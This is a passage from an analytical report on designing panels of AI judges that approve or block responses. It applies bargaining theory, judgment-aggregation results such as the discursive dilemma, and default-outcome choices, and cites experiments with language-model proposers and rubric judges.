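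Proposers also gain less than the theory predicts, and the gap grows as the game gets longer. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, explain the problem using an example in which three people divide a dollar by majority vote. Alice proposes first, then Bob, then Carol. Suppose they get 20, 30 and 40 cents respectively if all three proposals fail. In the third round, Carol would buy Alice's vote for 20 cents, because Bob's costs more, and keep 80. In the second round, Bob would therefore also buy Alice's vote for 20 cents and leave Carol with nothing. Carol should foresee this and let Alice take the whole dollar in the first round, even though Carol would get the most if every proposal failed.

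Few people reason this way. Among students at the California Institute of Technology, proposers who made an offer to one weak partner asked for an average of 77% in one-round games, 69% in two-round games and just over 50% in three-round games. Voters also gave more weight to fairness in the longer games, so proposers who offered their partner an even split did nearly as well as they could.

Language models may not share these habits. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people and GPT-4o did about equally well in a bargaining game but used very different strategies. The human results show that the theory can overstate the power of a role, but not how much it would overstate that power for a language model.

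### When each decision becomes the next default

In the models so far, bargaining ends once the members reach an agreement. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studied committees that meet repeatedly, where each decision stays in force until the members replace it. Three members divide a fixed sum in every period. A randomly chosen member proposes a new division, which needs the votes of the veto holder and one other member to pass.

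Suppose the current division gives half to the veto holder, half to Anna and nothing to Ben. When the veto holder proposes, it seeks Ben's support. Ben has no share to lose, but a larger share for the veto holder would leave less for him to claim when he proposes, so he wants compensation. In Nunnari's equilibrium, he asks for δ/(3 − 2δ) times Anna's current share. If δ is 0.75, he gets a quarter of the sum and the veto holder's share rises to three quarters. Anna now has nothing, so the veto holder seeks her support the next time it proposes. She accepts an eighth, and the veto holder gets seven eighths.

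Once one of the other two members has nothing, the veto holder rejects any cut to its own share, so that share never falls. Nunnari proves that, for any starting division and any discount factor δ, there is an equilibrium in which the veto holder gets arbitrarily close to the whole sum. If δ is below 0.6, the only stable division is the one that gives the veto holder everything. When members are more patient (δ is higher), there can also be equilibria in which all three keep something.

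The veto holder will sometimes accept a smaller share at first if the new division leaves one of the others with so little that a small offer will win its support later. If the veto holder never gets to propose, its share stays where it started.

Nunnari tested the model on 96 students at the University of California San Diego. Groups of three divided 60 tokens in each round, and after each round a die roll decided whether the game continued, with a probability of either one half or three quarters. Members voted mainly for their own gain. In both versions the veto holder's average share rose from round to round, and it rose faster when the game was more likely to end soon. Once the veto holder had at least 40 tokens, it still had at least 40 after the next round 97% or 98% of the time.

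According to the theory, divisions that gave everyone at least 15 tokens should have broken down at once, but they survived 80% of the time in the games that were more likely to continue and 55% of the time in the others.

This model would fit a panel of AI judges that keeps amending a written policy, because each version is the default when the panel considers the next amendment. It doesn't fit a chatbot whose default is the same refusal for every request. The model also gives reason for caution about a single response that goes through several accepted drafts, if each one replaces the refusal as the default.

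Under such a rule the proposer can gain even more than a veto holder. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Nageeb Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses a proposer who keeps making new proposals, each fitted to what has already passed. (Nageeb Ali is an economist, not the Ali who ran the language-model games.) The paper proves that, if the range of options is rich enough, the proposer gets its favourite outcome whatever the first default was, even though the voters look ahead. This result can't hold in general when every judge has a veto, because a judge that prefers the first default can keep it by rejecting every proposal.

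### Language models as proposers and voters

In the theory, a proposer that knows everyone's preferences works out which proposals will pass and picks its favourite of them. Ali's language-model games show that a model can fail to do this even when it is given all the payoffs.

The main experiment had 60 games under unanimity, with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model, as all three representatives. It had first passed a screening test in which it had to get at least 23 of 24 simple decisions right. Each game offered four plans with the same structure as in the game described earlier:

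| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's favourite | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Compromise that the second group requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Compromise that is better for the proposer | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

A proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model would foresee that the second group would veto the first plan, so it would offer the third.

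Before the proposer made its offer, the representative whose group would lose under the proposer's favourite plan could publicly request one plan. In all 60 games, it requested a plan that would leave every group better off. Two copies of the proposer then saw this request, all the payoffs and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw how many groups would gain under each plan.

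A plan that helped everyone passed in 6 of the 60 games without the counts and in 31 with them, a difference of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5).

The voters behaved exactly as the theory assumes. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative of the group that would have lost voted no on all 83 of the others. Only the proposer made mistakes. In 54 of the 60 games without the counts, it made an offer that was certain to fail, which left its own group worse off too. In the game in the table, its group got the fallback of 41 when it could have had 57. Even with the counts, the proposer picked the theory's predicted plan only 14 times, and the requested plan 17 times.

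The improvement only brought the proposer to about the level of chance. With the counts, it offered a plan that helped everyone about half the time, and two of the four plans did so. Always offering the requested plan would have put a mutual gain to the vote in every game, though Ali didn't test this. In an earlier set of 60 games, the counts raised the number of mutual gains from 1 to 37, but part of that effect may come from a repeated reminder of the three-vote rule, which only the proposer with the counts saw.

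The earlier GPT-4.1 games comparing majority rule with unanimity point to the same weakness. In each of the 12 games with conflicting interests, only one of the eight plans helped everyone. Under unanimity, the other two representatives never suggested that plan in their 24 counteroffers, and the proposers put it to a vote only twice. Ali replayed the 12 unanimity games with a proposer that saw the counts and was told to assume that groups vote for gains and against losses. This proposer chose the plan that helped everyone nine times instead of once, though nobody voted on the replayed offers. In the six games with aligned interests, the plan that was best for everyone always passed under both rules.

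For a designer, the low pass rate under unanimity is therefore partly a fault of the proposer, which better information can reduce.

These games leave out much of what would make the task hard in a real system. They had short menus and known payoffs, and because they allowed only one final offer, the judges had no reason to bluff. A panel of different models might also vote differently. Ali tested the effect of the counts on actual votes with only one model, and only under unanimity. Qwen3-Next and GPT-4.1 both date from 2025, and a stronger model may do the arithmetic without help.

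### Is a response like a sum of money?

Baron and Ferejohn's model and those built on it divide a fixed sum, so whatever one member gains, the others lose. When everyone shares the same response, several groups can usually gain together. For example, moving the response on fasting from 0.3 to 0.5 benefits the 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 groups. The 0.8 group can't win one neighbour's vote and leave the other with nothing, because any response that suits it also suits the 1.0 group fairly well. The shares of 0.73 and 0.13 depend on that kind of exclusion, so a designer shouldn't expect them when the groups share a written response.

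Some of the reasoning carries over. Suppose chance picks one of the four groups to propose, a rejection leads to one more round with a new draw, and the groups lose nothing by waiting. The second round would produce 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.6, which averages 0.5. The 0.3 group would end up 0.2 from its ideal on average, so in the first round it rejects anything above 0.5. The 0.8 and 1.0 groups would end up 0.3 and 0.5 away on average, so they reject anything below 0.5. Only a response at 0.5 can pass in the first round, whoever proposes it. Dividing a fixed sum under unanimity gives a similar result. The proposer keeps 0.4 when δ is 0.9, and its advantage disappears as the loss from waiting shrinks to zero.

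A fixed sum is a better model when space is short. If an answer can have only six paragraphs and three groups each want their own material in it, each paragraph given to one group leaves fewer for the others. Two groups could then agree to fill the answer and drop the third, as in majority bargaining. The groups may also compete over order, since only one point can come first.

Ali's games fall somewhere in between. In the example, the fallback is worth 125 points in total, the requested plan 169 and the proposer's favourite 181. Everyone has plenty to gain, but the proposer's favourite leaves the second group nine points worse off. A system that maximised the total would choose that plan, and only a veto would prevent that.

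Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that the single-offer model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. To predict an outcome, a researcher must specify the rules, what the proposer and the voters want, what everyone knows, and whether the voters look ahead. The designer of an AI system sets the rules and so doesn't have to discover them, but must still measure the groups' preferences and the AI models' foresight.

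## Choosing whether judges rule on each criterion or on the whole response

So far, each judge has given a single verdict on the whole response. A designer can instead give all the judges the same list of criteria and have them vote on each one separately. Suppose the rule is "release if honest and harmless", and three judges read a draft about extended fasting. Judge A finds nothing wrong with it. Judge B thinks it is accurate but will encourage dangerous fasts. Judge C thinks it exaggerates the benefits but won't hurt anyone.

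| | Honest? | Harmless? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three judges apply the rule correctly. One majority finds the draft honest and another finds it harmless, yet a majority would block it, which is an example of the discursive dilemma.

In a *by-criterion procedure*, the panel votes on honesty and harmlessness and then applies the rule to the results, so the user gets the draft. If each judge instead applies the rule privately and the panel votes only on whether to release the draft, a *whole-response procedure*, the user gets a refusal. The judges' opinions are the same either way, so whoever picks the procedure decides whether the user gets the draft.

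The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in courts. Slavkovik (2016) retells their example in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*. A plaintiff should win only if there was a contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds both, one finds a contract but no breach, and one finds no contract but thinks the defendant would have breached it. Two of the three judges therefore find a contract and two find a breach, but two rule for the defendant. Much of the legal literature on the topic is about when a court should vote on the reasons and when on the verdict.

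### Who gains from each procedure

With an "and" rule, the by-criterion procedure releases every response that the whole-response procedure would, and sometimes more. If most judges accept a response on every criterion, each criterion must have a majority. But each criterion can have a majority without most judges accepting the response on all of them, as with the fasting draft.

The gap between the two procedures grows with the number of criteria. Suppose three judges decide by majority, and each independently approves a response on any one criterion 90% of the time. With two criteria, the response passes 94% of the time if the judges rule on each criterion and 91% if they rule on the whole response. With ten criteria, the figures are 75% and 28%.

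The groups that most dislike refusals have reason to want judges to vote on each criterion, while those content with a refusal have reason to prefer a vote on the whole response. If judges B and C vote against release only when their groups would prefer a refusal, releasing the draft over their objections leaves two of the three groups worse off than if the system had refused by default.

The case for voting by criterion is stronger when the criteria are matters of fact. Suppose the draft really is honest and harmless, and each judge has a 70% chance of getting each criterion right. Each judge then approves the whole draft only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so a very large panel would almost certainly block the draft if it voted on the whole, and almost certainly release it if it voted by criterion. Dietrich and List prove that majority votes on yes-or-no criteria become more accurate as a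 panel grows if its members are competent, equally reliable and independent. They call these assumptions very unrealistic, and language models often make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three models each repeated at least 80 of another model's 84 confident errors. The argument is also weak when judges speak for different value groups, because B and C may both be right about what their groups want.

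Votes on whole responses can also go wrong when judges object for opposite reasons. Miller (2025), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, considers judges who each accept a range of positions on a scale, such as how far a model's answer leans politically left or right. Suppose one judge accepts anything from 1 to 6, another only 2 to 3, and a third only 4 to 5. A majority vote would accept answers at 2.5 and 4.5 but block one at 3.5, halfway between them.

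Miller solves this by asking separately whether an answer is too far left and whether it is too far right. Only one judge thinks 3.5 is too far left, and only one thinks it is too far right, so the answer passes. Miller proves that judges cannot gain by misreporting their ranges, provided they prefer collective ranges closer to their own. The designer can also set a different threshold for each complaint. But if a single judge can block an answer for being too far left, the panel must be unanimous to block one for being too far right. Otherwise the panel might block every answer.

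### Why no voting rule removes the dilemma

List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. When claims are linked as honesty, harmlessness and release are, no procedure meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of opinions that consistent judges could hold.
- It gives a verdict on every claim, and its verdicts never contradict each other.
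- It treats all judges alike.
- It treats all claims alike, deciding each one only from the votes on that claim.

The fasting draft shows why. Exactly two judges support each of the claims "it is honest", "it is harmless" and "it fails at least one of the two criteria", so the procedure must accept all three or reject all three. Both outcomes are contradictory, since rejecting all three would mean the draft is dishonest and harmful but meets both criteria.

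Replacing yes-or-no votes with scores doesn't help much. Suppose the judges score honesty and harmlessness out of 10, and a response's overall score is the lower of the two. If judge A gives 8 and 8, B gives 8 and 3, and C gives 3 and 8, the median is 8 for both honesty and harmlessness, but the median overall score is 3. Dietrich and List's 2026 theorem covers cases like this, in which one quantity depends on two or more others. The theorem doesn't require the procedure to treat all claims alike, but it adds other conditions, such as that the result must stay the same if a judge switches to the panel's verdicts.

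If the overall score is an average of the two criteria, averaging the judges' scores gives the same result whether they score each criterion or the whole response. But averaging also lets a judge lower the result by reporting a lower score than its actual assessment.

### How "and" rules produce vetoes

Suppose the designer keeps voting claim by claim, insists that the results never contradict the rule, and stops requiring equal treatment of the judges. Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019), in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, write the remaining requirement as

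*f*(*x* ∧ *y*) = *f*(*x*) ∧ *f*(*y*)

where *x* lists the judges' votes on honesty, *y* lists their votes on harmlessness, ∧ means "and", and *f* turns a list of votes into the panel's verdict. List and Pettit showed that only two kinds of procedure satisfy this. One ignores the votes and always gives the same verdict. The other is an *oligarchy*, in which the panel accepts a claim only if every member of a fixed set of judges accepts it. Each member of that set therefore has a veto on release.

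In the proof, a set of judges is "sufficient" if a claim passes when only they accept it. The judges who accept a response on both criteria are the overlap between those who find it honest and those who find it harmless. To avoid contradiction, this overlap must be sufficient exactly when both of those sets are.

So the overlap of any two sufficient sets is also sufficient, and by repeating the step we reach the overlap of all of them, which we can call *M*. Every larger set that contains *M* is sufficient too, because its overlap with *M* is *M* itself. A claim therefore passes exactly when everyone in *M* accepts it. (If *M* is empty, every claim passes, and if there are no sufficient sets, none does.)

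In the fasting case, a designer could let A decide alone, give two of the judges a veto, or give all three a veto. Only the last option treats the judges alike. Under it, C vetoes the claim that the draft is honest, B vetoes the claim that it is harmless, and both veto its release. The panel therefore blocks the draft, and its rulings are consistent with one another.

Using a different voting rule for each claim doesn't avoid this, as long as the panel accepts any claim that all the judges accept. If everyone agrees that a draft is harmless, the verdict on release has to match the verdict on honesty, so release and honesty need the same voting rule. By the same reasoning, release and harmlessness need the same rule, so all three claims share one. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) also finds that, under mild conditions, only oligarchies work for "and" rules.

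*Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2013) requires that no individual have a veto, meaning that whenever all the judges but one submit the same verdicts, the panel adopts them. It proves that no consistent claim-by-claim procedure can meet this requirement when the claims are linked like those in the dilemma.

An "or" rule has the opposite effect. Suppose a system releases a response if it is harmless or its contents are already public. The same proof, with "no" votes in place of "yes" votes, shows that the panel must accept a claim whenever any member of some fixed set accepts it. Any member of that set can therefore secure a release alone, and blocking one requires all of them.

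If one rule contains both "and" and "or", a single judge decides the outcome. An example is "release if the response is honest and harmless, or if it is clearly fiction". When everyone agrees that a response isn't fiction, the rule reduces to "honest and harmless", so release needs the approval of everyone in *M*. When everyone agrees that it is harmless, the rule reduces to "honest or fiction", so there must be a judge whose approval alone is enough. Both can be true only if that judge is the sole member of *M*.

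### Rules that are nearly always consistent

A designer might accept an occasional contradiction in return for fewer vetoes. Under majority voting, contradictions are fairly common if opinions are random. With three judges and two criteria, each judge can hold any one of four combinations of opinions, which makes 64 possible panels, and six of them produce a contradiction. As panels grow, the share approaches a quarter.

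Filmus and colleagues prove that any rule that almost always respects "and" must closely resemble an oligarchy or a constant rule. For any small distance δ, there is an error rate ε such that a rule that respects "and" in at least a share 1 − ε of cases gives the same verdict as an oligarchy or a constant rule on all but a share δ of possible votes. The same ε works for any number of judges. Ilan Nehama's earlier bound weakened as the number of judges grew, so it gave no information about a panel of 1,000 that contradicted itself once in every 1,000 cases.

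This theorem treats every pattern of votes as equally likely, which limits how well it applies to real panels. If a panel of 100 judges needed 90 votes to accept a claim and the judges voted by tossing coins, it would accept almost nothing, so mathematically it is close to a rule that rejects everything. But if real judges approve most responses, the panel might release many of them, and no single judge could block one. The theorem doesn't show how often such a panel would contradict itself in practice.

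### When the panel can leave a claim undecided

List and Pettit's conditions require a verdict on every claim. In *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, Dietrich and List (2006) study what happens if a panel can return "no judgment" instead. They require only that the panel accept whatever follows from the claims it accepts. If the procedure also treats claims alike and adopts any verdicts on which all the judges agree, it must still be an oligarchy, in which the panel accepts a claim, or its negation, exactly when every member of a fixed group of judges, the oligarchs, does.

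If the procedure also treats the judges alike, every judge is an oligarch. In the fasting case, the panel would then reach no judgment on honesty, harmlessness or release, and the designer would still have to decide what the user gets.

Requiring a large enough majority can also prevent outright contradictions, but it can leave some questions undecided. Suppose a panel of ten needs seven votes to accept a claim or its negation. Seven judges find a draft honest and seven find it harmless, but only four find it both. The panel declares the draft honest and harmless, but reaches no verdict on whether to release it.

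The designer can make a claim easier to reject than to accept by no longer treating claims and their negations alike. For instance, the panel could accept a claim only if every judge accepts it, and reject it if a majority rejects it. The panel would then block the fasting draft without reaching a judgment on either criterion, and every judge could still veto release.

In an *oligarchy with a default*, the panel adopts the oligarchs' opinion on a claim when they agree and otherwise uses a verdict that the designer set in advance. If A and B are the oligarchs and the default is "no" for every claim, the panel finds the fasting draft honest but not harmless and blocks it, whatever C thinks.

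The designer can't choose these verdicts freely. If disagreement counted as "yes" and the oligarchs were B and C, the panel would find the draft honest and harmless, even though both had voted to block it. An "and" rule therefore needs "no" as the default verdict on every claim, and an "or" rule needs "yes". The wording of the release rule determines whether disagreement blocks a draft, regardless of whether blocking is the better default for users.

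### Ways out of the dilemma

Other procedures avoid both contradictions and vetoes by letting the votes on one claim affect the verdict on another. A judge can then manipulate the panel by misreporting its views to bring the verdict on some claim closer to its own view. Dietrich and List prove that only procedures that decide claims separately can be immune to this manipulation. Whether judges attempt it depends on how much they know about the other votes and whether they care about being truthful.

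**Letting the criteria decide.** The panel can take a majority vote on each criterion, such as honesty or harmlessness, and release any response that passes them all, without a separate vote on release. This gives a consistent set of reasons, but the panel can end up releasing a response that every judge would block. Suppose there are three judges and three criteria, and each judge objects on a different one. Every criterion passes by two votes to one, so the panel releases the response.

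The way the designer divides the criteria can also change the verdict. Suppose one judge thinks a draft will harm the user, another thinks it will harm other people, and the third sees no harm. If "harmless" is a single criterion, the draft fails by two votes to one. If the designer splits it into "harmless to the user" and "harmless to others", the draft passes both by two votes to one.

Judges can manipulate this procedure by misreporting their views on a criterion. In the fasting case, B wants to block the draft but will lose the vote on harmlessness. If B also claims that the draft is dishonest, it fails on honesty by two votes to one and is blocked.

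*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) proves that finding a useful lie under this procedure is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is weak protection against lying, because difficulty in the worst case doesn't show that typical cases are hard, as Mossel (2020) points out about voting in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*. With two criteria, for example, B can easily see which lie to tell.

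A majority vote on release alone doesn't have this weakness, since a judge that cares only about the result can't do better than vote for the result it wants. But it leaves the panel without agreed reasons. If the proposer gets a revision round, the majority verdicts on the criteria would show nothing wrong with the draft.

**Setting an order of priority.** *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) describes a method by Bezalel Peleg and Shmuel Zamir in which a panel judges claims in a fixed order. If the earlier verdicts imply an answer to the next claim, the panel adopts that answer. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote.

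If the panel rules on honesty, then harmlessness, then release, it releases the fasting draft. If it rules on release first, it blocks the draft. If it then rules on honesty, it finds the draft honest and so has to call it harmful, although two of the three judges think it is harmless. If it rules on harmlessness second instead, it finds the draft harmless and has to call it dishonest. The order therefore determines what the user gets and which fault the proposer will try to fix.

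Whoever sets the order of the votes has the most power to manipulate the result, but judges can manipulate it too. When the order is release, honesty, harmlessness, judge A can protect the finding that the draft is harmless by pretending to think it is dishonest. The draft then fails on honesty, which leaves the panel free to vote on harmlessness and pass the draft on it.

**Picking the nearest consistent verdict.** The panel can also choose the consistent set of verdicts with the smallest total disagreement with the judges' own.

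| Possible set of verdicts | Differences from A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, harmless, release | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Honest, harmful, block | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Dishonest, harmless, block | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Dishonest, harmful, block | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

In the fasting case the method produces a three-way tie. The designer could break it by giving some claims more weight, but this brings back the original choice between ruling on each criterion and ruling on the whole response. If disagreements about release count double, both winning sets block the draft, whereas the panel releases it if disagreements about the criteria count double.

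A judge can also break the tie by lying. If B calls the draft dishonest as well as harmful, "dishonest, harmless, block" wins with a total of three. B gets the block, but on a ground B doesn't believe, and the ruling also calls the draft harmless, which B rejects. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) studies manipulation of a standard version of this method. It needs several definitions of a successful lie, because a tie can leave more than one result to compare.

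**Relying on opinions that line up.** *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting is consistent, and so avoids the dilemma, if the judges can be lined up so that, on every claim, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. The majority then always agrees with the middle judge.

A, B and C cannot line up like this. A would have to stand in the middle, since A agrees with B about honesty and with C about harmlessness. But A is the only judge who favours release, so the judges on both sides would disagree with A. A designer could check past votes for such an order, but a panel whose members care about different things is unlikely to have one.

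### What language models do with lists of criteria

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of using a list of criteria. Language models wrote principles that might explain people's choices between pairs of responses in three datasets. For each new pair, a model then recorded which response each principle favoured, or that the principle didn't apply.

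The researchers reached an overall verdict on each pair of responses in several ways, including taking a majority vote over the principles and asking a language model to pick a response after giving it the whole list. With the principles held fixed, these two methods agreed 73.4% of the time, averaged over 18 combinations of datasets and models. Filtering out poor principles and rewriting vague ones raised agreement to 78.4%.

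With the original principles, the language model's overall verdict correctly predicted people's choices 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the majority vote. With the improved principles, the gap almost disappeared, at 65.5% and 64.6%.

This is related to the dilemma because in both cases the same criteria give different results depending on how they are combined. But the 27% disagreement doesn't measure how often the dilemma occurs. One model applied all the principles, so the majority was a majority of principles, not of judges. There was also no rule, such as "honest and harmless", for deriving the right answer from the principles. The model giving the overall verdict could weigh some principles more heavily or consider things that weren't on the list. Some of the disagreement was probably noise, since a model applying the same principle to the same pair twice picked the same response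 only about 81% of the time.

To measure how often the dilemma occurs, a designer would need several judges, a stated release rule, and each judge's verdicts on every criterion and on the whole response. The designer could then count the cases in which every judge applied the rule correctly but the majority verdicts on the criteria conflict with the majority verdict on the whole response.

Language models can't be relied on to pick a winner only when one response is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told six open-weight models which of two responses was better on each of five criteria and asked them to apply this rule. If each response was better on something, the models had to answer that the case was undetermined. The instructions explicitly banned choosing a winner by counting the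 criteria on which each response was better.

With their reasoning modes off, all six models got every clear case right, but they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 undetermined cases. Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels on the two responses to see which choices were stable. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same response both times, that response was better on more criteria, so these choices matched the majority rule that the instructions had banned.

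Reasoning almost eliminated these errors in the models that Pan and colleagues tested with it, leaving two in 9,720 judgments. But those models still received the verdict on each criterion and didn't have to work it out from the responses. GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, was tested on reading the responses itself, with instructions that didn't say how to trade off the criteria. In 29.8% of 400 conflicts, it picked a winner without stating the trade-off it relied on.

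A judge that behaves like this under the rule "release if honest and harmless" might approve a response it considers dishonest because the response does well in other ways. A designer who wants votes on the whole response can prevent this by asking each judge about each criterion and having an ordinary program apply the rule to that judge's answers. The program's result then counts as the judge's vote, so each vote follows from the judge's stated reasons.

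## Choosing what happens when no response passes

In the fasting example, a deadlock would have led to a refusal, and the user got a response between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on who proposed. If the designer changes only that default and keeps the same four groups (with ideals of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0) and the same vetoes, different groups benefit.

Suppose the default is an unfiltered draft that urges long fasts on anyone who asks. Every group thinks this goes too far, so it sits at 1.5, past the end of the scale. The 0.3 group dislikes this default so much that it would accept anything on the scale. The 1.0 group minds it least, and its judge rejects anything below 0.5, because a response at 0.5 is as far from the group's ideal as the default is. The only veto that rules out any response on the scale now belongs to the most permissive group instead of the most cautious one.

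| Default | Response if the 0.3 group proposes | If the 0.5 group does | If the 0.8 group does | If the 1.0 group does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (refusal) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 (a few general warnings) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 (a short summary) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 (the unfiltered draft) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

If each group is equally likely to propose, moving the default from 0 to 1.5 raises the 0.3 group's average distance from its ideal, from 0.2 to 0.4, and lowers the 1.0 group's from 0.5 to 0.3.

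Every default from 0.3 to 1.0 is in the core, so no proposal can replace it. A designer who picks a default in that range therefore picks the outcome, whoever proposes. The resulting system passes both the default test and the role-swap test however unfair its default is, as does a system that refuses every request.

A better default can also leave most groups worse off. All four groups prefer a few general warnings to a refusal. But with the warnings as the default, the 0.3 group likes them enough to reject anything above 0.4, so the other three groups end up farther from their ideals, on average, than if the default were a refusal.

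### Six possible defaults

| Default | What the user gets in the fasting case | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.3 to 0.6 | Groups that mind a refusal least |
| Neutral summary | The summary, if it is between 0.3 and 1.0 | Whoever writes it and decides which views count |
| Several labelled answers | All four groups' answers | Groups that want the material to be available |
| Unfiltered first answer | The first draft, if its author's group can block changes | The group that drafts first |
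| Asking the user | Whatever the user picks | The user, and groups that agree with the user |
| Lottery among the groups' favourites | 0.65 if the groups agree, otherwise a random favourite | The two middle groups |

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a way to choose a neutral summary. Researchers would ask people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly represents their view among others. People can agree to that more easily than they can agree that it is the answer they wanted. By default, the AI system would give the answer with "maximum equal approval", meaning the same percentage of each side approves of it and that percentage is as high as possible. If 90% of one side and 40% of the other approve of one answer, and 55% of both approve of another, the system would give the second.

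This favours small groups, because each side counts equally whatever its size. But someone has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray would include only positions that many people hold or that perhaps affect many people, and admits that it is hard to say whether this includes belief in a flat earth. On the most heated topics, even the best answer might get only 20% approval from each side. If every judge has a veto and the summary is in the core, the summary's writer has a proposer's power without facing any veto.

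**Several labelled answers** work well when groups disagree about emphasis. In the Senegal case, a reader who wants only the economics could skip the other answers. Labelled answers don't work when groups disagree about whether information should be available. If the user can open the 1.0 group's answer on fasting, the 0.3 group has lost, however that answer is labelled. The 1.0 group would then have no reason to accept a single response with less detail.

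Designers may treat **the first answer** as a technical fallback and not notice how often the system uses it. In Kaesberg's experiments, a tied vote led to another round of discussion, and if the last round also failed, the first agent's answer stood. One voting rule let agents approve as many answers as they liked. With the smaller of two Llama 3 models, agents approved so many that they kept tying, and the fallback decided 59% of questions from a general-knowledge test. This fallback also removes the drafter's reason to compromise. If a draft stands until everyone agrees to change it, the group that wrote it can propose its ideal and veto every change.

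**Asking the user** would settle much of the Senegal case, where one group's criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it. It works less well for fasting, because the cautious group worries about users who would choose badly. It also ignores other people the answer might affect, and whoever writes the options still decides what the user can choose.

A **lottery** would pick one group's favourite answer at random. If the four groups have equal chances, the response would be on average 0.35 from the ideals of the 0.3 and 1.0 groups, and 0.25 from those of the two middle groups. To avoid the lottery, the 0.3 group will accept anything up to 0.65 and the 1.0 group anything from 0.65 up, so only a response at exactly 0.65 can pass. If the groups' dislike of a response grows faster than its distance from their ideals (with the square of the distance, for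 example), anything from about 0.56 to 0.74 can pass. The designer could also weight the lottery by group size. But if the groups fail to agree, the system answers at random, and with equal chances a quarter of users would get full detail on a risky practice.

Power-sharing governments can also hand the decision to somebody else. Levy and O'Flynn (2024), in *Vetoes, deadlock and deliberative umpiring*, describe Northern Ireland, where vetoes contributed to several suspensions of the joint institutions, the most recent of which ended in early 2024. During that suspension, civil servants essentially ran the region, and a British minister took some of the decisions. Any party content with that arrangement had little to fear from a deadlock. In Bosnia, an internationally sponsored High Representative can impose a decision when the local parties fail to agree, but it is unclear who this official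 is accountable to. An AI company that sends deadlocks to its own policy staff would also face the question of who those staff are accountable to.

### When to prefer a cautious default

Refusal is a good default when a bad answer is much worse than no answer. If releasing a harmful response is 20 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the system should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The ratio depends partly on whether anyone can undo the mistake. A user who gets a refusal can often rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but nobody can take back instructions for making a weapon once they have been released.

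Refusing can be the more dangerous error, though. For example, someone who has already fasted for two weeks may need to know how to start eating again safely.

The reason the judges disagree also matters. If they disagree about whether a fasting schedule is dangerous, that is some evidence of risk. In the Senegal case, they disagree about what belongs in the answer, and a refusal wouldn't make anyone safer.

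Kaesberg found that requiring strict agreement helped when the right response was to decline to answer. Panels of Llama 3 agents answered questions about a passage and were supposed to mark a question as unanswerable if the passage didn't contain the answer. On the unanswerable questions, consensus rules did better than voting, and stricter consensus rules tended to do better still. Kaesberg's explanation is that many of these questions were designed to mislead. Once one agent proposed a wrong answer, others voted for it, whereas consensus required several agents in a row to make the same mistake.

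Voting did better on questions that the passage did answer, and also overall. On a 100-point scale that measures overlap with the correct answer, voting averaged 57 against 44 for consensus with the smaller model, and 70 against 56 with the larger one. These averages leave out the rule that often produced ties. Kaesberg attributes the overall result to the larger number of answerable questions, so a system that should decline most of its requests might do better with consensus.

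This evidence is about how much agreement to require, and is little help in deciding what to do when there is no agreement. The agents had to agree that a question was unanswerable, whereas a default takes effect when agents fail to agree. They were also looking for facts, and both models are far weaker than current ones.

Community Notes, on the social network X, has another kind of cautious default. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and X shows a note only if people with different viewpoints rate it helpful. The system infers the sides from the data, as Stray points out, so nobody has to define them in advance. If a note doesn't get enough support, readers see the post without it, which favours the post's author. A note that only one side finds helpful stays hidden even if it is accurate, which probably happens most on topics where people rate notes along party lines.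 Showing every note until someone objected would favour note writers, including those who write misleading notes.

### Unanimity as protection

The best-known defence of giving everyone a veto is in Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Its chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* is about external costs, the costs that other people's decisions impose on someone. A factory imposes such a cost when its smoke dirties the neighbours' houses, and so does a majority when it outvotes a minority that must accept the result without compensation. In one example, many owners drill into the same pool of oil. An owner with modern equipment may want a collective limit on drilling, but could lose out if the majority sets the quotas. Only a unanimity rule guarantees that the owner won't have to accept a harmful decision.

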